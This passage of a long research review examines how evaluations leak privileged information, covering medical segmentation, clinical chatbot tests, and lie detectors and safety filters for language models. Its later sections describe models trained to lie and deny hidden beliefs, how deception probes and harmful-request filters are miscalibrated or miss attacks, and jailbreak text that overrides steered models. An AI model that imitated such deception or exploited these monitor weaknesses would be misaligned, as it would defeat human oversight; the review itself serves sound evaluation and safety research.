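|---|---|
| None | 45.3 |
| One round, from a person | 65.3 |
| One round, from the correct outline | 65.4 |
| Repeated, from the correct outline | 75.4 |
| Repeated, from a person who sees each result | 84.8 |

When a person serves as the recovery procedure, the privileged-information gap is 0.1 points for one round of prompts and −9.4 points for repeated prompts. People did better than the script with repeated prompts because they could see what had gone wrong and learn which clicks worked, while the script followed a fixed rule. Their lead was smaller against a better model, MedSAM2, which is adapted to medical images. With the best computed prompts, it scored 83.1% and 84.0% on the two test collections, compared with 84.5% and 87.0% for people using SAM.

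Even the people had some privileged information, because the test images were slices through the centre of each nodule's correct outline. They did not have to search a whole scan for a nodule or decide whether there was one.

Magg and colleagues found, as would be more expected, that scores fell when people supplied the prompts. They trained 20 medical students to follow the same definitions as the script, then asked them to place boxes and points on bones and implants in 404 CT slices. Every model they tested with the students' prompts was sensitive to small differences between those prompts.

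Their design may miss some of the problem. They first compared 11 models using computed prompts and tested only the best ones with the students' prompts, so they could have excluded a model that handles human error unusually well. The students also marked structures only as "bone" or "implant". A script then used the correct outlines to work out which bone each mark belonged to, help that a real user who confused two bones would not have.

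Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *BREPS*, collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people for 500 images, some of them medical. The boxes looked similar, but the outlines that models drew from them varied widely in intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. One version of SAM had an average IoU of 83% on heart scans and 61% on breast ultrasound images, with a standard deviation across users of 10 points on both. Testing with tight boxes made from the correct outline consistently overestimated the quality that users would get.

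Moskalenko and colleagues also report an average gap of 30% IoU "under realistic prompt variation". That figure seems to come from an algorithm that searches for the best and worst boxes a person might plausibly draw, so it shouldn't be read as the loss for a typical user. On the other hand, the participants saw the target area highlighted before they drew each box. The study therefore measures how well people draw around a tumour they have been shown, not whether they would have noticed it.

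A test that supplies a box around the tumour is fair if the model's users could supply one too. A radiologist who has already found a tumour and wants its outline can draw a box, so a test with boxes drawn by radiologists matches that use. If a developer claims that the model finds tumours in screening scans, any box is privileged, even one that a person drew, because it reveals that there is a tumour and where it is. The model then needs a procedure for recovering the box from the image. *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a second model to predict it. A developer could instead use an automatic model that needs no prompt, but the five that Dong and colleagues tested scored 10% to 22% lower than people using SAM.

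### Case summaries written with the answer in mind

Exam questions for doctors typically describe a patient's age, symptoms, history and examination results in one paragraph. The person who wrote the question knew the diagnosis and chose facts that point to it. A chatbot that answers such questions doesn't have to gather any information itself.

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used a test called CRAFT-MD to measure how much a case history prepared by an expert helps a model. They gave each of 2,000 case summaries, mostly from US licensing questions, to a language model that played the patient. The model under test questioned the patient and then made a diagnosis. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

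| What GPT-4 received | Choosing from four diagnoses (%) | Naming the diagnosis unaided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The written summary | 82.0 | 48.6 |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7 | 26.4 |
| Only the patient's first description | 52.0 | 13.3 |
| A summary of the conversation | 66.9 | 27.2 |

When GPT-4 could choose from four diagnoses, it scored 19.3 points lower if it had to hold a conversation. One possible reason is that the facts were scattered over many messages. To test this, Johri and colleagues condensed each conversation into a paragraph that contained only what the patient had revealed. This recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points. When GPT-4 had to name the diagnosis without options, condensing the conversation recovered only 0.8 of 22.2 points, which was within the noise.

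Missing facts probably explain much of the rest. Dermatologists reviewed 45 of GPT-4's conversations and judged that it had gathered the complete relevant history in only 71%. Wording may matter too, since all of the original summaries the dermatologists checked used technical medical language, while the simulated patients used it in only 7% of conversations. In Harvard Catalyst's *How Good Are AI Clinicians at Medical Conversations*, Johri says such summaries often contain "buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process".

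The four answer options are also privileged information, since patients don't arrive with a list of four diagnoses that includes the correct one. Removing the options lowered GPT-4's score on the written summaries by 33.4 points, a larger drop than the conversation caused. This figure exaggerates the loss because some questions had several reasonable answers without the options. But on the skin cases, dermatologists scored 86% with the options and 87% without them, so most of those questions were still answerable.

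GPT-4 is now an old model, and the other three in the study were weaker, but at least one independent study has found the same pattern. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery exam questions and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

A written summary is a normal input for software that doctors use after interviewing a patient. Tests of that software should still use notes that a doctor wrote before knowing the diagnosis, because an exam author leaves out most of the irrelevant details that real notes contain.

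### Members of the public with the same chatbots

The simulated patients in CRAFT-MD were unusually helpful, giving relevant and complete answers 94% of the time. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used real people, randomly assigning 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

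The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Alone, with the full scenario (%) | In conversation with a participant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Participants using the models then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. The people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group's rate.

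On average, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario but 68.6% of the time in conversation, a loss of about 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. More than half of the total loss therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, and missing information can't explain that part.

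The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, so ignoring good advice does not fully explain the participants' errors. 38.7% of the conditions that participants listed were correct, so they were barely better than the chatbots at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. A chatbot that listed fewer wrong conditions, or explained which was most likely, might have helped.

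Missing information probably explains much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. Sixteen began with only some of the necessary facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. But the chatbots also made mistakes with the facts they had. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, yet one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, while the models tested alone received the study's own questions.

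The study may not reflect how patients behave when they are actually ill. Participants had a clear written description that real patients lack, so the loss of information could be greater in real life. But real patients also have more reason to keep asking.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models, as CRAFT-MD does. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The simulated users' success on a scenario did not predict how well people named conditions in it, and only weakly predicted how well people chose a course of action. A conversation with a simulated patient is a better test than a written summary, but it can still give too high a score.

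### The first message to a newer chatbot

The three models in that experiment date from 2024, and current models know more medicine. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, looked at how newer models handle a vague first message. They argue that most tests begin after someone has turned the patient's complaint into a clear medical problem, and that doing so is much of a doctor's work. In a 1975 study they cite, doctors could reach the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone in 66 of 80 new cases.

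They wrote four cases that open with a short, harmless-sounding message and tried each once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning. None of the models asked about long-term illnesses or regular medication, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be fatal.

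A short instruction to ask about urgent symptoms first reduced premature replies from nine to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medication at the start. This is a small demonstration, not an estimate of how often chatbots fail, and the researchers point out that early advice isn't always unsafe.

Hua and colleagues' main test also supplied information that a real patient might not. The patient's messages followed a fixed script, so the diabetes came up later whether or not the model asked about it. They therefore repeated two of the cases with a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked. They conclude that the instruction did not reliably get the models to obtain the decisive facts.

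The information a patient volunteers can also include someone else's judgement. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned friends or relatives who had played down the symptoms. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the advice in the same study was more accurate when the descriptions included vital signs or laboratory results, though few people have laboratory results to hand when they ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital.

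## Lie detectors and safety filters for language models

A lie detector for language models has an easier task if testers give it the exact words that contain the lie, just as a box around a tumour helps a model that outlines tumours. Developers want lie detectors because a model may say something false even when it has the correct information. They also want safety filters that catch harmful requests or false answers before anyone acts on them.

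Many lie detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers record the activations during honest and dishonest statements and fit a set of weights w that separates the two. For a new answer with T tokens and activations h₁ to h_T, the score is often an average:

score = (1 ÷ T) × Σₜ w · hₜ

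Other detectors analyse the model's reply to a follow-up question, such as whether it has just lied. A safety filter can also be a probe, or it can be a second language model that judges the request or the answer.

| Tool | What a test may supply | What a real system would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The exact words to examine | Find the relevant passage in a long answer |
| Follow-up question | The statement to ask about | Decide which statements to question |
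| Filter for false answers | The correct answer | Check the claim some other way |
| Filter for harmful requests | The type of harm, or examples of the attack used in the test | Handle harms and attacks that nobody listed |
| All of these | Labelled examples from the tested setting, to choose the threshold | Set the threshold on other data |

For short factual questions, software can find the answer within a reply fairly well. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) describes probes that read only the tokens containing the answer itself, such as a name in the middle of a long reply. A separate program, partly a language model, uses the question and the reply to find those tokens. It doesn't need the correct answer, so a real system could use it as a recovery procedure. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o located the answer tokens with 96.62% accuracy. However, the researchers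 allowed up to five attempts per reply and dropped the replies for which extraction failed, which a deployed system would still have to judge.

### Thresholds and stored examples

Almost all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so its operator can tolerate only a low rate of false alarms. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test labels is as unrealistic here as in anomaly detection. A common alternative is to run the filter on harmless prompts and set the threshold so that, say, 5% of them raise an alarm. This needs no labelled attacks, but the harmless prompts have to resemble what real users write.

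Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested filters that read the internal activity of four open models. When they set the threshold on a curated collection of instructions, one filter, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts instead of 5%. On Llama-2, it caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across 12 families but flagged 23.6% of the harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced false alarms to 5.4% and detection to 57.0%. An operator could also set the threshold on its own traffic, so 57.0% is the fairer forecast of detection in deployment.

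AUROC doesn't show this problem because it averages over every possible threshold. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. At that limit, none of the filters that read internal activity caught more than 41.6% on average. Research on lie detectors often doesn't report results at such strict limits. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, reports AUROC and recall at a default threshold of 0.5, and leaves strict limits on false alarms to future work. That is suitable for studying how models represent different kinds of lie, which is the paper's purpose, but a buyer would also need to know the recall at a strict limit.

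MTK also compares each request with 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones built like one family of attacks, using none of the test prompts. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the chosen family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Stored examples of the tested attack are a fair input if the developer claims only to catch known attacks, but they are privileged information if the claim covers new ones.

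### Why it is hard to label a lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such statements. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a statement as strategically deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

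Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, with no intention of misleading its owner. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

A model may also be playing a role. In one test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a story scene that described its own posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may therefore have treated the exercise as fiction.

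Instructions can change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it believed it. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie could therefore be wrong.

They consider five ways around these problems, such as using the model's written reasoning to label statements or training a model to lie on purpose. They find all five useful but none sufficient. Labels based on written reasoning, for instance, miss any deception that the model doesn't write down.

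Uncertain labels are a different problem from privileged information. A detector tested with exactly the inputs it would have in use can still get a meaningless score if some of the statements labeled as lies are honest. Withholding an input doesn't fix this. Wrong labels can also make a good detector look bad, whereas privileged information usually makes a detector look better than it is.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found signs of labelling errors in part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of labelled lies. In that part, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly under neutral wording but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. A second model, trained not to refuse such questions, checked the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If every disagreement were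 a labelling error, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87) ÷ 2, or about 0.77. The checking model makes mistakes too, so the real limit is probably higher.

### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

In the same study, from June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build a test with better labels. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They trained 13 models to hide secrets of seven kinds. One kind of model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

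To check that the models held these beliefs, the researchers kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the belief, then looked for it in new situations. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model, compared with 49% for an earlier model from Liars' Bench. This is evidence of a real belief, but it doesn't prove that the models held it every time they denied it.

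The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on the trained models' lies. The last column gives the AUROC on the trained models.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
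| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans to yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, so two of the detectors were almost useless on the trained models. When the researchers put the secret about gender in an ordinary model's instructions instead of training it in, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training probably made the lies harder for it to detect. The other two still scored about 0.5 without the training, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie at all.

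The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds for all three detectors to flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, without using labelled lies from the trained models. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Finding that threshold would require labelled lies from the model under suspicion, which an auditor doesn't have, so 0.52 is the relevant result.

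A fourth detector, which used GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, did much better, scoring 0.82. The judge read each model's reasoning and answer and rated its confidence that the model was lying. The researchers first removed the system prompt from the transcripts because it could contain the instruction to lie, which would have given the judge privileged information.

The judge still had an easier test than the others, because the researchers had selected for beliefs that a reader could see in the written reasoning. This selection biased the test but gave the judge no privileged information, since the judge would also see the reasoning in real use. The judge's 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on models that hide a belief without writing it down.

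Each set of test questions also included direct questions about the model's hidden behaviour, mixed with questions about behaviours it didn't have. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to guess what to ask. The scores therefore measure how well a detector recognises a lie once someone has asked about the right subject.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still help as part of a wider audit. All 13 trained models came from two closely related versions of Qwen, so results on other models may differ.

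### How one probe's threshold went wrong

The Apollo probe comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that result only by following the published code where it appeared to differ from the paper's description.

The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so its threshold should be the average score that only 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. Calculating the threshold from whole answers lowered detection on a set of role-playing lies from 96% to 73.2%.

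Pooling tokens across answers can make a threshold too low. Suppose that of 100 harmless answers, 97 have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and three have five tokens each, all scoring 0.9. Only 15 of the 19,415 tokens score high, which is less than 0.1%, so a threshold of 0.2 looks strict, but it flags three of the 100 answers. A threshold that is too low catches more lies, but it also raises more false alarms than the developer reports.

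The discrepancy made the detector look more reliable than it was, but the paper gives no evidence of leakage, such as test labels influencing the threshold, which was set using harmless calibration answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

### False answers that are easy to spot without the question

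Filters for false answers have another weakness, which is that the wording of an answer can reveal its label. In September 2026, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited 14 benchmarks with a simple classifier that never sees the question. It uses six features of each answer:

- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- how much the vocabulary varies
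- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how often it hedges

On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, this blind baseline had an AUROC of 0.973. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so length alone identifies most of them. The HaluBench benchmark takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA, and the six features scored 0.971 on those items. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, they scored 0.821, compared with 0.710 for word count alone.

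Length is a shortcut, like the hospital signatures in X-rays, not privileged information. A filter that learned to rely on it would flag long, correct answers once deployed. The audit shows that a high score on HaluEval QA is weak evidence that a filter can recognise false statements, unless the filter also works on answers of equal length. It doesn't show that any published filter relies on length.

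The case against TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, is less clear. The six features scored 0.715 on it, mainly because of negation. But when a question assumes something false, a correct answer often has to deny it, so negation is partly a legitimate clue.

Namjoo and colleagues also offer a program to repair the dataset. It repeatedly removes the pair of answers that does most to make the surface features useful, then restores any pairs it can without exceeding a chosen limit. This cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the six features' AUROC to 0.528. Other clues may remain, because the program checks only these six features. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a small language model, trained on the answer choices without the questions, was right 83% of the time on the current version of TruthfulQA. Some of that success may come from factual knowledge rather than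 from recognising a style.

### Monitors that receive the correct answer

A monitor that is given the correct answers can find false statements without detecting deception. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that only looks up stored replies. Nothing inside the model would distinguish a lie from an honest reply, but a monitor that knew the correct answer could still catch the lie. Such a monitor relies on its own knowledge of the correct answers, which are not supplied in live conversations.

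Privileged information can still be useful for labelling test data. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-Nano the question, the tested model's reasoning and answer, and the reference answer, and had it decide whether the response was deceptive. A false answer alone was not enough, because the tested model might have made an honest mistake. GPT-5-Nano's labels for deceptive responses matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 0.916.

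The detectors that Asad and colleagues tested were separate and didn't use the reference answer. The simplest used the tested model's own rating of how likely its answer was to be correct, and treated a low rating as a sign of deception. Its AUROC reached 0.99 when the model was instructed to give a false answer, and 0.89 when it deceived without being asked to. The researchers hid these ratings from GPT-5-Nano, so the labels couldn't depend on the signal being tested.

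The F1 of 0.916 therefore measures the quality of the labels, while the AUROCs measure the detector. A company that advertised the 0.916 as the accuracy of a monitor for live conversations would be quoting an oracle score. The AUROCs are also limited, because they are the best results from several models and tests, and some models trained to answer falsely on cue rated their false answers as likely to be true.

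### Fixes tested on requests already known to be harmful

After a filter flags a harmful request, the system can send a standard refusal, or it can steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that makes a refusal more likely. Researchers often test these methods only on requests they already know to be harmful. They are then using labels to decide when to apply the method, whereas a real system would need a detector.

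Suppose a fix works on 95% of known harmful requests, and the detector in front of it catches 80% of them. If the fix works equally well on the requests that the detector catches, the system protects against

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

or 76% of harmful requests. The oracle score is 95%, so the privileged-information gap is 19 points. If the fix and the detector tend to fail on the same requests, protection could be as high as 80%. If they fail on different ones, it could be as low as 75%.

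The detector also determines how many harmless requests receive the fix. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the detector flags 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 1.6% of the flagged requests are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 94% of the requests flagged by the same detector would be harmful.

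| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The lower rows are generous, because a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer harmful requests too. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged requests. Refusing 4,995 reasonable requests would annoy many people, while adding a short safety note to the answers might do little harm.

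In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (November 2026), Mankash, Prasad and colleagues tested a detector and a steering fix separately and then together. They compared a small model of their own new design with a conventional one, using 100 requests about making explosives and 100 similarly worded requests about harmless objects, such as a birdhouse.

| Result (out of 100) | New design | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
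| Detector alone: hazardous requests caught | 99 | 86 |
| Detector alone: harmless requests flagged | 8 | 1 |
| Fix alone: known hazardous requests refused | 100 | 2 |
| Both together: hazardous requests refused | 99 | 2 |
| Both together: harmless requests refused | 9 | 0 |

The conventional model shows why the combined test matters. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.987, but the complete system provided almost no protection because the fix changed none of the 86 responses it was used on. The model would have refused the other two requests anyway. With the new design, replacing the known label with a detector reduced refusals by only one in 100.

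That gap is small partly because the test was easy. The detector had to recognise only one type of harm, which the researchers had chosen in advance. They trained it on 160 labelled requests and set its threshold on 40 more, half of them hazardous. The final test used new sentence patterns but the same contrast between explosives and harmless objects. The researchers also judged whether the model had refused by the next token alone. In all 99 successful cases that token was "not", and they didn't check how the response would have continued.

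The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. The conventional model's single false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If 100 in 100,000 requests were hazardous, only about 1.2% of the new design's alarms would be correct at an 8% false-alarm rate. A developer would need to test thousands of harmless requests to measure a rate low enough for real traffic.

Improving the response to flagged prompts can't make up for a weak detector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares steering with a standard refusal, both triggered by the same detector, and finds no advantage for either. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, and both methods acted on those false alarms. *ALTSTEER* (2026) examines two earlier detectors that trigger steering. One flagged many ordinary maths questions, and the other missed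 many harmful prompts.

A fix that applies to every request needs no detector, so researchers can use the labels only to sort the results, without giving the system extra information. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested steering of this general kind, meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. It worked on those requests, and the models largely continued to refuse plainly harmful ones. But when text designed to get around the models' safeguards was added, the steered models complied with harmful requests much more often than before steering. Even without privileged information, success on the requests a fix is meant for doesn't establish that the whole system is safe.

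## What the cases share and where they differ

In every case so far, someone or something else did part of the work the system was supposed to do. The table shows who or what did it, how researchers found out, and one main figure for each case. The figure for coding agents comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which ran eight models on 300 programming tasks before and after deleting the projects' later history.

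| Case | Extra information | Who supplied it | Entry point | Could a real system recover it? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | Whether the answer is right | Test script | Stopping decision | Partly, by reviewing its work or running a project's tests | Removing the label: 89.7% fell to 41.8% |
| Continual learning | Which task an item belongs to | Testers | Input | Partly, by guessing the task | Removing the label: 98.6% fell to 64.0% |
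| Video prediction | The actions so far | Annotators | Input | Partly, with a recogniser | Substituting recognised actions: 62.3% fell to 30.3% |
| Anomaly alarms | Where each incident starts and ends | Scoring script | Scoring | Not when the alarm sounds | Random alarms: F1 of up to 0.969 |
| Anomaly thresholds | The best threshold for the test set | Researchers | Threshold | Partly, from other data | A label-free threshold: F1 fell from 0.244 to 0.16 |
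| Datasheet agent | The expected value | Prompt program and item writers | Input | Yes, by reading the datasheet | Code review; no gap measured |
| Simulated users | The reference query | Testers | Input, through the user's replies | Partly, by asking a real user | Hiding the query: up to 10.4 points |
| Search agents | Published answers | Websites | Input, through search | Not for a new question | Blocking one site: about 15 points on affected questions |
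| Coding agents | The later bug fix | Benchmark builders, by oversight | Input, through project history | No | Deleting later history: up to 8.0 points |
| Forecasting backtests | Later news | Search engine | Input, through search | No | Sorting pages by leak: Brier score of 0.108 with leaks, 0.242 without |
| X-rays from two hospitals | The hospital's signature | Equipment and staff | Input | No need, but its link to disease changes | Blind baseline of 0.861; outside hospital: 0.931 fell to 0.815 |
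| Harmonised brain scans | The patient's diagnosis | Researchers | Input, through preprocessing | Yes, roughly, by trying each diagnosis | Unadjusted scans: 0.84 fell to 0.81 |
| Diagnosis codes | Diagnoses listed after discharge | Hospital coders | Input | Partly, from earlier stays | Codes alone: AUROC of at least 0.971; no gap measured |
| Sepsis warnings | Orders that reveal a suspicion | Doctors | Input | Not before a doctor acts | Earlier cutoff: 0.62 fell to 0.47 |
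| Skin growths | Surgical ink | Doctors | Input | Not before an examination | Same growths with ink: false alarms rose from 17 to 58 |
| Collapsed lungs | Chest drains | Doctors | Input | Not before treatment | Splitting the test set: 0.94 with drains, 0.77 without |
| Lung nodule outlines | Prompts from the correct outline | Test script | Input | Yes, if the user has found the nodule | Prompts from people: 65.4% became 65.3% |
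| Case summaries | The relevant facts, already selected | Exam authors | Input | Partly, by interviewing the patient | A conversation instead: 82.0% fell to 62.7% |
| Lie detectors | Questions on the hidden subject | Testers | Input | Only by guessing what to ask | Reading the test design; no gap measured |
| Safety fixes | Which requests are harmful | Testers | Decision to intervene | Partly, with a detector | Detector and fix together: 100 refusals became 99 |

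In 16 of the 20 rows, the privileged information reaches the system as input. In the other four (the retry loops, the corrected alarms, the tuned thresholds and the safety fixes), testers used labels to make a decision for the system, so checking only the inputs would miss them. These four are easy to find in the test code, because some line of it has to read the labels.

### Handed over, hidden or found

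The cases differ in how the system gets the privileged information. Testers may provide it openly, as with a task label, it may be hidden in the data, as with surgical ink, or the system may find it during the test. The cases also differ in whether the information is absent in real use, less accurate, or related to the outcome in a different way.

| | Absent in use | Present but noisier | Present, with a changed link |
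|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | Answer key, later diagnosis codes | Task label, action history, box around a tumour | Patient numbers that reveal the data source |
| Hidden in the data | Ink or drains, for patients no doctor has seen | An exam author's choice of facts | Hospital signature, length of an answer |
| Found by the system | Published answers, later bug fixes | Replies from a user who has seen the query | Search rankings shaped by later events |

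The way to look for privileged information depends on how it got into the evaluation. If testers supplied it, reading the code and the prompts should be enough to find it, though people overlook things even when they are looking. When Ye and Lin had a second person rederive the required answer strings, the instructions gave "1.7" as a formatting example, which was the answer to one of the 25 items. An earlier draft of the instructions had given away four answers.

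People often can't see hidden information, so finding it takes an experiment. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that image models pick up traces of JPEG compression and of the camera model, and that they became more sensitive to these traces as the correlation with the labels grew stronger.

Evaluators have to check every run for answers that the agent found. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the remedy each type defeats. Keeping the test set private stops a model from training on the items, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding answers left in the test environment. Whether that happens depends on the model, its tools and the run, so a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out for later users. Angulo and colleagues recommend reading the transcripts. They also recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment, because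 the agents' transcripts were altered in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

Which score is relevant depends on the case's column. If the information will be absent, the relevant score is the one measured without it. If it will be noisier, the relevant score is the one measured with a recovered version of it. If its link to the outcome will change, the relevant score comes from a setting where that link is different. A case can change columns when the claim changes. For example, a box around a tumour changes columns when the product is for screening.

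Sorting real tests this way takes judgement. Two outside coders applied Angulo and colleagues' scheme to 29 documents and agreed only 55% of the time on how each document dealt with answers found during the test. After a clarification, most of the remaining disagreements were about whether that type applied at all.

### Which clinical cases resemble an answer key

A useful way to identify privileged information is to ask whether anyone needed the correct answer for that patient to produce the input. In two clinical cases, they clearly did. Some versions of ComBat use the patient's diagnosis to adjust the scan, and a script computes the box for a segmentation model from the correct outline. A list of four diagnoses that always includes the right one is a weaker example.

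Diagnosis codes are only a partial parallel. A coder who enters "brain death" has read how the stay ended, so a model that predicts death from that code has effectively been given the answer. A code for diabetes reveals much less. Case summaries are also a partial parallel, because the author knew the diagnosis when choosing the facts, but a doctor could have gathered the same facts by asking.

The other clinical cases are analogies. Ink and antibiotic orders reflect a doctor's suspicion, which can be wrong. Ink on benign moles more than tripled the false alarms, which a correct answer key could not have done. A chest drain is closer to an answer key, since a doctor inserts it after diagnosing the condition the model is meant to detect. The hospital signature is the loosest analogy because it carries information about a group of patients and cannot separate the sick from the healthy within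 one hospital.

### What a blind baseline proves

A blind baseline is usually the easiest check to run, and it works on both open and hidden information. It reveals when someone could pass a test using only the suspect information, as with the diagnosis codes. The baseline needs as many attempts as the real system had, because the best of many random attempts can look like skill, as Lyu found with anomaly metrics.

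A high blind baseline still doesn't prove that a model relies on the suspect information. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, separates the two questions in an audit of benchmarks whose labels often come from simple rules. Shao first measures how well metadata alone predicts the labels, as a share of the full system's accuracy. Then Shao gives each question the evidence that belongs to another question, keeps the original labels, and computes

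evidence dependence = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence

The clearest example is SNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model given only the second sentence was right 59.8% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. The second sentence isn't strictly metadata, but the same logic applies. Four language models did use the first sentence, however, since they lost between 26 and 37 points when Shao shuffled the first sentences. This test doesn't rule out that they also used clues in the second sentence.

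Shuffling can also mislead. A simple model based on word frequencies lost no performance under shuffling on SNLI, probably because it was too weak to relate the two sentences. Shao repeats near-zero results with stronger models. On a rebuilt version of HotpotQA, the stronger models also lost almost nothing, but 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so a model could be right 96% of the time by always giving that label. In the opposite problem, metadata looks only moderately predictive (a ratio of 0.643) and the evidence still has no effect. This appeared only in a dataset Shao built to demonstrate it.

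### What the other checks catch and miss

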